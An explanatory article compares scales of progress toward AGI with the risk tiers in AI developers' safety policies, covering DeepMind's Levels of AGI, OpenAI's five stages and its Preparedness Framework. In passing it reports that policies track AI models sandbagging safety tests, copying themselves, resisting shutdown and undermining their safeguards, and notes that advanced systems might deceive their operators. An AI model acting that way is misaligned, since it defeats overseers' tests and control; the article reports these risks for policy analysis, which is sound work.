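# Scales of progress toward AGI and risk tiers in AI developers' safety policies

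## Two kinds of scale and what each is for

Companies that build advanced AI systems rate them on two kinds of scale. One tracks progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people, though definitions differ. The other sorts models by the severe harm they could make possible, and therefore by the protection they need. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on September 1, that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the higher of the two danger thresholds for cyberattacks in its safety rules. Two days later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

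Only the "Critical" level came with obligations. OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards for a model at that level during development as well as before release. Brockman's remark was an opinion about how far AI has come, and the technology site Android Authority noted that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI.

A scale of progress toward AGI, or general capability ladder, ranks AI systems by how broadly and how well they perform. Reaching a level does not by itself require any action. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 proposal from Google DeepMind by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, a system counts as "Competent AGI" once it does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill. Forecasters can predict when systems will reach each level, the public can use the levels to follow progress, and investors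 can use them to judge what a company may soon be able to sell. Policymakers use ladders too, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a paper by Google researchers, argues that weak measurement of progress leaves them poorly placed to write effective rules.

A risk tier is a level in a safety policy that requires specific safeguards or a specific review once a model reaches it. Its main readers are the developer's safety staff, who must have the safeguards ready in time, and regulators, who want to know whether the developer followed its rules. A cyber tier also gives people an attacker might target, such as software maintainers or a hospital's network administrator, a reason to patch sooner. During its tests, for example, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in widely used browser software, and OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the software's maintainers.

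Both kinds of scale often use numbered levels, which makes them easy to confuse, but their numbering comes from different sources. Morris and colleagues trace the AI Safety Levels, a risk scale from the developer Anthropic, to laboratory biosafety levels, which set the precautions staff must take and require stricter containment for more dangerous microbes. For their own scale of progress, they drew on the levels of driving automation defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. Those levels describe how much of the driving a car can do, from no automation to full self-driving.

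### The if-then form of a safety policy

A safety policy is a developer's published rules on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Companies give these documents various names (responsible scaling policy, preparedness framework, frontier safety framework), but most share a form that the policy analyst Holden Karnofsky called an "if-then commitment". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives his formula: if a model has capability X, then risk mitigations Y must be in place. Karnofsky argued that people can make such commitments without agreeing on whether the danger is near. Someone who thinks no model will help build a weapon in the next twenty years loses little by promising to act if one does.

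The standard example comes from biology. In *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the commitment is that if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction, the developer adds tighter security, access controls and real-time monitoring. The full commitment has five steps.

The developer starts with a threat model, which describes a specific path by which an AI model could cause severe harm, including the actor, the means and the damage. For example, a person with an undergraduate science degree and no specialist training might use sustained expert advice from the model to cause an outbreak of a known disease that kills a great many people.

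The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which is a description of the ability at which a risk tier begins. To do this, it asks what an AI model would have to be able to do before this path became a serious worry. In the example, a model crosses the threshold when it can give someone with basic training enough help to produce a known biological threat. A model that only recites textbook facts about disease doesn't cross it, because those facts are already available in a library.

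Developers then test whether a model has reached a threshold. Nobody can test the real-world danger directly, so they rely on proxies. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these included trials of how much the model helped novices and a public benchmark of questions about laboratory work, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of published policies by a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, because a model that declines half the questions will look weaker than it is, and an attacker may find a way around the refusals. Some developers also set a warning level below the threshold, since a model may keep improving between rounds of tests.

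If the model reaches the threshold, the developer puts safeguards in place to lower the risk. Some restrict how people can use the model, through training it to refuse, classifiers (smaller programs that screen questions and answers), account monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. METR points out that the first group depends on the second, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or access limits.

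Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model to everyone, release it only to vetted users, hold it back, or stop training until safeguards are sufficient. Policies differ on how early safeguards are required. OpenAI's "High" threshold requires safeguards before release and security controls during development. Its "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards against the harm during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

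### Uplift, designation and safety case

The biological example turns on uplift: how much a model raises a person's or group's ability to do something, compared with doing it without the model. Suppose that a person of the kind in the threat model would succeed with probability *p₀* using ordinary sources and *p₁* with the model's help. The uplift is then *p₁ − p₀*, and if *N* such people try in a year and a success does damage *D*, the extra harm to expect is

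*N × (p₁ − p₀) × D.*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, that 20 people try each year, and that each success kills 10,000 people. Each attempt's chance of success rises by less than a percentage point, but expected deaths rise by 1,800 a year. This is why a developer may worry about a model even if nearly every attacker who used it would still fail.

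Nobody knows *N*, and estimates of *p₁* rest on the stand-in tests. Policies mostly use adjectives instead, requiring the help to be "meaningful", "significant" or "material". Bengio and colleagues contrast this with aviation and nuclear power, where explicit numerical risk thresholds are normal.

Developers also define the comparison "without the model" differently. In the policies that METR quotes, OpenAI measures biological uplift against the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI, and Amazon against other publicly available research and tools, such as internet search. OpenAI's baseline is fixed while Amazon's rises as public tools improve, so a model could count as giving uplift under one policy but not the other. xAI's biology and chemistry test instead requires that the system answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, which measures how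 often the safeguards fail but not how much an answer would have helped.

A designation is a developer's statement that it treats a given model as being at a given risk tier. The developer may make one because the evidence shows that the model has crossed the tier's threshold, or it may make a precautionary designation because it cannot rule that out. Several companies released models with extra safeguards on a precautionary basis in 2025. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and on September 1 it concluded that the model met the threshold. A tier alone is therefore better evidence of how a developer is handling a model than of what the model can do.

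A designation also doesn't measure the danger of the product people use. Google DeepMind defines its thresholds as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm "absent mitigation measures". A high-tier model with good safeguards may well be safer in use than a slightly weaker model with none.

To argue that its safeguards are good enough, a developer can write a safety case. Bengio and colleagues use the term for a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that the risk of running a system in a given setting is acceptable. For the biological example, it might set out the routes by which a novice could get dangerous help, the results of experts' attempts to break the safeguards, and the reasons for thinking that monitoring would catch the attempts that got through. An argument that holds for a few hundred vetted researchers may fail when the same model is open to anonymous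 members of the public. Under Google DeepMind's policy, a model that has reached a misuse threshold goes to outside users only after an internal governance body has judged the safety case adequate.

### How common safety policies have become

Anthropic published the first safety policy, developed with METR, in September 2023. When METR first compared such policies, in the August 2024 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, three developers had detailed ones (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). By the latest edition, published in December 2025, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA had joined them, bringing the total to twelve.

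Much of the growth followed the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish a policy of this kind. Four more signed later. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had still published nothing, including Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. It listed two more, IBM and Samsung, whose documents covered something narrower or different.

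METR counted how many of the twelve policies contain each of nine elements:

| Element | Policies out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Set timing or frequency of tests | 9 |
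| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |

The twelve policies all agree on the commitments that are easiest for a company to make. They agree less on the conditions that would trigger action. Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA grade or manage risk without capability thresholds in METR's sense, and five of the twelve policies do not commit to testing a model's full capabilities, which any threshold depends on. METR helped invent this type of policy, so it is not a disinterested observer, but it supports its counts with long extracts that readers can check.

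The policies overlap more in the dangers they cover. METR names biological weapons, cyber attack and automated AI research as the most common threat models. Going by its table, eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons (Cohere's is the exception), ten cover cyber attack by name, and six cover automated AI research. The harm from automated AI research is indirect, because a model that does the work of AI researchers could speed up the arrival of every other dangerous ability and leave less time to prepare for it. A few policies also cover large-scale manipulation or models that escape human control.

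These counts describe the end of 2025, and at least one entry is out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that METR had used. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund report that the new version drops the commitment to pause and the references to cyber operations.

Lawmakers have also adopted the risk-tier format. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk. Under the bill, a single incident is catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

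It is hard to say how much protection these policies provide. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have done little to check whether companies keep to them, partly because the policies are new and there are no standard audits. The Future of Life Institute says more bluntly in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that the policies "have weak teeth".

Shared vocabulary can also make companies' rules look more alike than they are. In the 2025 versions of their policies that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta does not release a model it rates "High", OpenAI may release one once it has safeguards in place, and Microsoft requires further review and mitigation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that where thresholds cannot be compared or audited, a company can choose its own pace of release and still claim to meet commitments similar to its competitors'.

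## Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

The term "Competent AGI" comes from a scale that Morris and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published in November 2023. They wrote it because people meant very different things by "AGI", and they began by comparing nine definitions. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", which no system did in 2023. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig held that that year's chatbots were already AGI because they could handle so many topics, languages and kinds of task. With definitions this different, two people could agree about everything a system could do and still disagree about whether it was AGI.

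Morris and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a grid. One axis is performance, or how well a system does a task compared with people. The other is generality, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Narrow systems do one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

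| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems, as placed in 2023 | General systems, as placed in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Human workers behind a software interface, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Google Assistant, IBM's Watson | None |
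| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generators Imagen and DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero and Stockfish (chess) | None (this would be artificial superintelligence) |

"Levels of AGI" describes the placements as approximate. Level 4 was originally named "Virtuoso" and later renamed "Exceptional", the term used in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan for that level.

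From level 2 upward, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, which is a higher standard than a comparison with all adults. Most people can't translate Finnish into Korean, so even a poor translation program outperforms most people. The program is rated Competent only if it does at least as well as the median person who knows both languages.

A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, even if it does better on some. Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and tasks that required factual accuracy. They therefore classified the systems as Emerging AGI overall.

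The grid is coarser on breadth than on depth. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) replace its two columns with five levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, reports their criticism that Morris and colleagues treat generality as binary. The criticism is fair for the columns, but the "most tasks" rule also accounts for breadth, since a chatbot moves from Emerging to Competent by becoming good at more things.

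A general system at level 5, the top of the scale, does a wide range of tasks better than any human. Morris and colleagues suggest that it might also do things no human can, such as communicating with animals. A later Google DeepMind paper, *From AGI to ASI* (2026), describes superintelligence as more capable than large organizations of humans. This is probably a more demanding standard, because a system could outperform every individual and still fall short of what a company with thousands of specialists can do.

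### The principles behind the levels

Morris and colleagues drew six principles from the nine definitions of AGI. These principles explain why their framework describes AI systems rather than setting rules for them.

The levels rate what a system can do, not how it does it. A system does not have to think like a human or be conscious, so the scale can be applied even though scientists have no agreed method for detecting consciousness in a machine. Physical skills add to a system's generality but are not required for AGI.

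The levels also measure potential rather than deployment, so a system that can do the tasks in a test has reached the level even if nobody uses it. If the definition were based on how many jobs AI has replaced, reaching a level would also depend on legal, ethical and social decisions that have little to do with the technology. But because the levels leave out deployment, they give little indication of a system's effect on the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that economists don't expect a general technology to transform society through its generality alone. It must also keep improving, spread through the economy and prompt other inventions.

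Potential can be hard to rate, as the image generator DALL-E 2 shows. Morris and colleagues rated it Expert because it produced better pictures than most people can draw, but not Exceptional, because it drew hands with the wrong number of fingers. They added that in practice it might be only Competent, since most users couldn't write the prompts that brought out its best work (skilled users were selling theirs). They concluded that tests should approximate performance in real use, which somewhat conflicts with rating potential. Safety testers face less of this problem because they look for the most a model can do.

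Finally, the scale covers the path to AGI rather than a single endpoint, so rival definitions can be placed on it. The view of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig corresponds to Emerging AGI, while OpenAI's standard of replacing human labour is closest to Exceptional AGI. "Levels of AGI" describes Competent AGI as the best match for many of the older definitions and says that systems reaching this level might bring rapid social change.

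### What the paper says about risk

Morris and colleagues wanted the levels to help people think about danger. They hoped each level would eventually have its own list of new risks, and they offered a first sketch.

For AGI below Expert and narrow systems at every level, "Levels of AGI" attributes most of the expected harm to what people do with AI, whether by accident or from malice. At Expert, it predicts job losses and economic disruption as AI becomes able to replace workers in more industries. Some risks would shrink, because a more able system makes fewer mistakes. The paper places most concerns about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, at Exceptional and Superhuman. A system that outperforms its operators across a broad range of tasks might deceive them in pursuit of a goal that its designers had specified badly. Rapid progress through the levels is also dangerous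 if it outpaces regulation and diplomacy, since the first country to build superintelligence could gain a large military advantage.

"Levels of AGI" does not require safeguards at any level. For example, it does not specify who may use an Expert AGI system or how the developer should protect its weights. It says that risks are "likely" to appear at a level or that concerns "may" arise there, and it calls a fuller analysis of the risks at each level a critical step that still has to be done.

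A general level also doesn't show which abilities a system has. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which systems acquire strong skills may matter for safety, for example if a system masters chemical engineering before it acquires strong ethical reasoning. Such a system could still be rated Emerging AGI, the same as a system that writes decent essays and knows little chemistry. Someone who wants to make a weapon needs help with a few specific tasks, and a model's performance on other tasks matters little to them.

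The risks also depend on how people use the system. The paper includes a second scale with six levels of autonomy: no AI, AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert that leads the work, and an agent that acts on its own. People who use AI as a tool may lose skills they no longer practise, and people who consult it may trust it too much or fall for manipulation. For full autonomy, the paper lists misalignment (a system pursuing aims its designers didn't intend) and the concentration of power as risks.

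Higher levels of AGI make more autonomy possible, but designers can choose to give a system less. Morris and colleagues compared this to a self-driving car whose owner may still want to take the wheel for pleasure, to teach a learner, or when weather obscures the sensors. The same model, at the same AGI level, could therefore be a modest risk as an adviser and a serious one as an unsupervised agent. Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to suit Exceptional AGI and above, but allowed that a lower-level system might warrant more autonomy on tasks it did well.

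"Levels of AGI" discusses Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, which appeared while the paper was being written. It proposes that a future test of AGI include items matched to the dangerous abilities in Anthropic's policy, which would tie points on the DeepMind scale to particular risks and protections. This proposal is the best evidence of what the researchers thought their scale could do, because it would be unnecessary if an AGI level already settled which safeguards a system needs. They acknowledged that a public test of, say, advanced biochemistry gives malicious actors something to optimise for, but still leaned toward including such items because most of the skills have good uses too.

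### Why there is no agreed test

Morris and colleagues published no test to go with the levels. The rule for a general rating shows what is missing. Let *T* be the set of tasks that count, and let *q(t)* be the percentile of skilled adults that a system matches on task *t*. The system reaches the level with threshold *p* if

*(number of tasks in T with q(t) ≥ p) ÷ (number of tasks in T) ≥ θ.*

The paper sets *p* at 50 for Competent, 90 for Expert and 99 for Exceptional. It does not specify *T*, the list of tasks, or *θ*, the share of those tasks that a system must pass.

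Both the threshold *θ* and the choice of tasks can change a system's level. Suppose that a system matches the median skilled adult on 85 tasks out of 100. It is Competent AGI if *θ* is 80 per cent, but still Emerging if *θ* is 90 per cent. If the testers then add 20 projects that take a person several weeks, and the system fails them all, its share falls to 85 out of 120, or 71 per cent, and it is Emerging under either threshold. Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but below 100 per cent, since individual people also have uneven abilities and we still call them generally intelligent. They also ask whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory.

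No list of tasks can be complete, so "Levels of AGI" recommends a "living" test to which people keep adding tasks. A system that passed most of the test, including new tasks invented by the testers, would count, for practical purposes, as having reached the level. It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level, because testers only need to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

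Measuring human performance for the comparison is itself a large job. Each task needs its own sample of people with the relevant skill, and the samples must be big, because among 100 participants the 99th percentile depends on the best one or two. Testers must also decide which tools the people may use. Morris and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, where the useful comparison may be with a driver who has modern safety aids. The tasks that best resemble real work tend to be open-ended, so people have to judge the results, which is slower and more open to dispute than marking multiple-choice answers.

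### Attempts to score general ability

Three of the eight authors (Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg) also co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), which breaks general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs such as speech or actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

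In the proposed procedure, testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions kept private so that the system can't have seen the answers in training. They give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Then they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty. The result is a profile with ten values and no overall grade.

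The 2023 paper uses a different comparison group, so a system that beat the median school-leaver in all ten faculties would not automatically be Competent AGI, which requires it to match the median skilled practitioner at most tasks. A system's profile also leaves out "propensities", such as its willingness to take risks, which the authors consider critical for decisions about deployment.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* does not score any real systems. Its three sample profiles are hypothetical because the authors think existing tests are not good enough, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google released the paper alongside a $200,000 contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition platform, to design tests for those four faculties and for executive functions.

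*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does give real systems numerical scores. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores ten abilities taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

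| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total score more than doubled in about two years, but the scores for memory storage stayed at zero. Memory storage covers tasks such as recalling the ending of a novel draft a day after the user shared it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers hide this gap by letting models read enormous amounts of text at once, which takes a lot of computation and fails for work that builds up over days or weeks.

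GPT-5's score of 57 is the percentage of available points it earned, not a percentile, so it doesn't place the model above the median adult and has no fixed equivalent among DeepMind's 2023 levels. The authors concede that the equal weights are a choice, and the examples are all in English. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited it in practice.

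*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the same objection to the arithmetic. Adding up the scores assumes that abilities can compensate for one another, so a high score in one can hide the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give GPT-5 an overall score of zero because it scores zero on memory. That is too harsh for a model that does so much well, but it shows how much the overall score depends on the formula.

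Hendrycks and colleagues also list kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including "Pandemic AI", which could engineer new infectious pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could run complex attacks on critical infrastructure. Like Morris and colleagues, they allow that a system could be dangerous in one field while well short of general intelligence.

Neither project has produced an up-to-date score. In August 2026 the Hendrycks and colleagues website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so placing a newer system requires judgment. In his spring 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd still placed the models of that time at Emerging. He thought they were expert at coding tasks that take a person several hours, but worse than almost all humans at managing anything that lasts more than a couple of days, such as hiring a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Some of his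 examples may be out of date, because GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions on ARC-AGI-3, a test of finding one's way in unfamiliar environments without instructions.

Claims that AGI has arrived seldom refer to any of these scales. In *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, examined the statements that Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made after Astra's release. It found that neither man had named a definition or a test. Legg called such announcements premature and stood by his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

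The meaning of AGI varies even within Google DeepMind. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said in January 2026 that AGI must have all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity, and physical skills as well. This is a far higher standard than Competent AGI. Marcus (2026) quotes the definition with approval in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* (2026), the consultancy Forrester declared that Astra was "competent AGI", but it was referring to the first stage of its own four-stage scale.

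## OpenAI's five stages and its Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has its own five-stage scale of progress, which does not include the term AGI. Its leaders showed the stages to staff at a meeting on July 9, 2024, and planned to share them with investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward ‘Human-Level’ Problem Solving* (2024). OpenAI already had a separate scale for risk in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023. No threshold in any version of that policy depends on the five stages.

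### Five stages and few criteria

The short descriptions below come from an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) repeated. *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* (Goldman, 2024) and the payments news site PYMNTS gave fuller definitions of some stages.

| Stage | OpenAI's short description | Fuller definition in news reports |
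|---|---|---|
| 1, Chatbots | AI with conversational language | The kind of AI available in mid-2024 |
| 2, Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools |
| 3, Agents | Systems that can take actions | Can spend several days acting on a user's behalf |
| 4, Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Can develop innovations |
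| 5, Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | None |

OpenAI told its staff that its systems were at stage 1 and close to stage 2. Outsiders could not check this because the company published no test, pass mark or list of tasks for any stage.

Someone using the short descriptions could place a model at stage 3 or 4 well before someone using the longer ones. A program that books a restaurant table meets the short description of stage 3 because it takes an action, but the longer description requires working unaided for several days, which is far harder. At stage 4, a search tool that finds the right chemistry paper meets the short description because it aids invention, but the longer one requires the system to do the inventing itself.

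The stages also do not all measure the same thing. Stage 2 is about how hard a problem the system can solve, stage 3 about how long it can act on its own, and stage 5 about how much work it can do. A system that could run errands for days but could not solve doctoral-level problems would meet the description of stage 3 but not stage 2. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided this difficulty by rating performance and generality separately and putting autonomy on a second scale.

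Goldman asked where AGI belongs on the scale. It could be stage 5, stage 4 if the invention were something like a cure for cancer, or a sixth stage that OpenAI hadn't announced. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter doesn't settle this, because a system could outperform people at most economically valuable work without being able to run a company. Stage 5 may be beyond AGI, because organizations do things that no single person can.

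Axios suspected that AI companies were "transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another". That seems a fair criticism of the definitions, although loose definitions matter less when nothing depends on them. According to the business news site Quartz, OpenAI's executives drew up the stages and could change them after hearing from employees, investors and the board. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2024) quotes a July 23, 2024 post on X in which OpenAI called the levels "a work in progress" and promised to share more soon. OpenAI does not appear to have published fuller criteria since.

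OpenAI attached no duties to any of its five stages. If its leaders decided that a model was an Innovator, they would not have to test it further, delay its release or guard its weights more closely unless the Preparedness Framework required it.

### The four levels of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four categories for rating models: cybersecurity, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy. Model autonomy covered a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and do AI research. Each category had four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In persuasion, for example, a Low model could write something about as convincing as a poor article, and a Medium model could match a typical newspaper opinion piece. A High model could match a person able to change minds across a whole country, and a Critical model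 could persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI described its thresholds for Medium, High and Critical as speculative estimates.

Testers rated every model twice in each category, first without safeguards and then with them. For the first rating, they used versions trained for the particular misuse they were worried about. The rating without safeguards determined how well OpenAI had to protect the model from theft. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or below.

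OpenAI illustrated the procedure with an imaginary model that testers rate High in persuasion. In the example, the company delays the release and tightens security so that foreign disinformation groups can't steal the model. Staff then add safeguards until the model's rating with them in place falls to Medium. An outside auditor confirms the result, and the company releases the model.

A rise in one category was enough to trigger these rules. OpenAI reasoned that abilities in different domains don't necessarily improve at the same rate, so waiting for all of them to rise could mean acting too late. A model that was excellent at writing cyberattacks and mediocre at nearly everything else would get a low general rating on the DeepMind scale, but its skill at cyberattacks would still trigger the Framework's rules.

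### Why OpenAI dropped Low and Medium

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), took effect in April 2025 and kept only High and Critical. The weapons category shows how the levels changed:

| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 (biological and chemical only) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model is about as useful as textbooks and search engines | No longer a level |
| Medium | It gives experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | No longer a level |
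| High | It lets an expert develop a new threat, or helps people with basic training create a threat | It helps people with a basic technical background create a known threat |
| Critical | It lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone create a known one, or makes one from start to finish without a person | It lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one from start to finish without a person |

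OpenAI explained that Low and Medium "were not operationally involved" in its safety work. The 2023 rules support this, because a model at either level could go on sale, and moving from Low to Medium did not change what OpenAI had to do about the model.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that one could see the lower levels, Low and Medium, as having no function. He was still sorry to lose them, because they helped people compare models. He had treated the four levels as a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 meant no danger and 4 meant that training should stop, so he could describe a model as partway between two levels. Without Low and Medium, the framework does not distinguish between models below High.

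OpenAI does promise to publish its capability test results in each tracked domain for major releases, so specialists can still see a model getting closer to High. Other readers no longer get a rating they can understand. OpenAI removed the part of its risk scale that worked like a scale of progress, since it described how far models had come and required nothing further. Removing it made the Framework tidier as a set of rules but less useful for warning the public.

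The remaining levels also changed meaning. In the 2023 version, safeguards could lower a model's rating from High to Medium. In the 2025 version, the level describes the model's underlying ability, so safeguards don't change it. Both versions allow OpenAI to release a model with High underlying ability if its safeguards are good enough, but under the 2025 version the model is still rated High when released.

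The definitions also changed. Under the 2023 version, a model was Critical if it could help anyone, even a person with no training, create a known biological weapon. The 2025 version lists the same ability under High. A reader who compares a rating from 2024 with one from 2026 needs to know which version OpenAI used for each.

### How OpenAI chooses the risks it tracks

The 2025 version deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold is much higher than the one California's Senate Bill 53 sets for a catastrophic incident.

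OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable path from the AI model to the severe harm.
- Measurable: testers have, or can build, tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a believable threat model leads to harm on the scale just described.
- Net new: people could not bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools of 2021.
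- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a workable remedy.

Three domains met the criteria for OpenAI's Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tests models for these capabilities before release and prepares safeguards in advance.

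OpenAI also has a lower tier of Research Categories, which it studies but for which it has set no High or Critical thresholds. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to this tier because much of the necessary knowledge is classified and a builder would also need fissile material and specialized equipment. The other four categories concern the model's own behaviour: acting for long periods without direction, copying itself and resisting shutdown, undermining the safeguards placed on it, and "sandbagging", which means performing worse on a safety test than in real use.

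Sandbagging shows a weakness in the second criterion. A model that hid its abilities would spoil the tests for every tracked domain, but OpenAI is less likely to track sandbagging the harder it is to measure. OpenAI plans to respond by finding a way of testing that overcomes the problem or by assuming a cautious upper limit on the model's abilities, which is sensible if testers suspect sandbagging in the first place.

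Persuasion no longer appeared on either list. OpenAI held that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria and that many needed society-wide solutions. It would handle them through its usage rules, such as limits on political campaigning, and by investigating influence operations.

Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. He suspected that the fifth criterion had excluded persuasion because people can usually correct a false belief later. But people convinced by a very persuasive system might not want to change their minds, which would make the harm hard to reverse. His argument is stronger than OpenAI's for a model at the old Critical level, which could by definition convince almost anyone. OpenAI's approach is easier to defend for ordinary political advertising written by a chatbot.

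### What High and Critical require

A model is at High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, for example by helping a novice make a known pathogen. It is at Critical if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", such as by helping an expert design a pathogen that has no vaccine and is as deadly as the worst known ones.

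OpenAI decides on a level in several steps, beginning with automated tests. It sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best tools available. OpenAI still regards the result as a lower bound, since people may later find better ways to use the same model.

The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior OpenAI staff. The group can conclude whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts. It weighs all the evidence, so a high test score alone does not determine the level.

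If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report. It lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each, and how well those safeguards work. The group then recommends whether to go ahead, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

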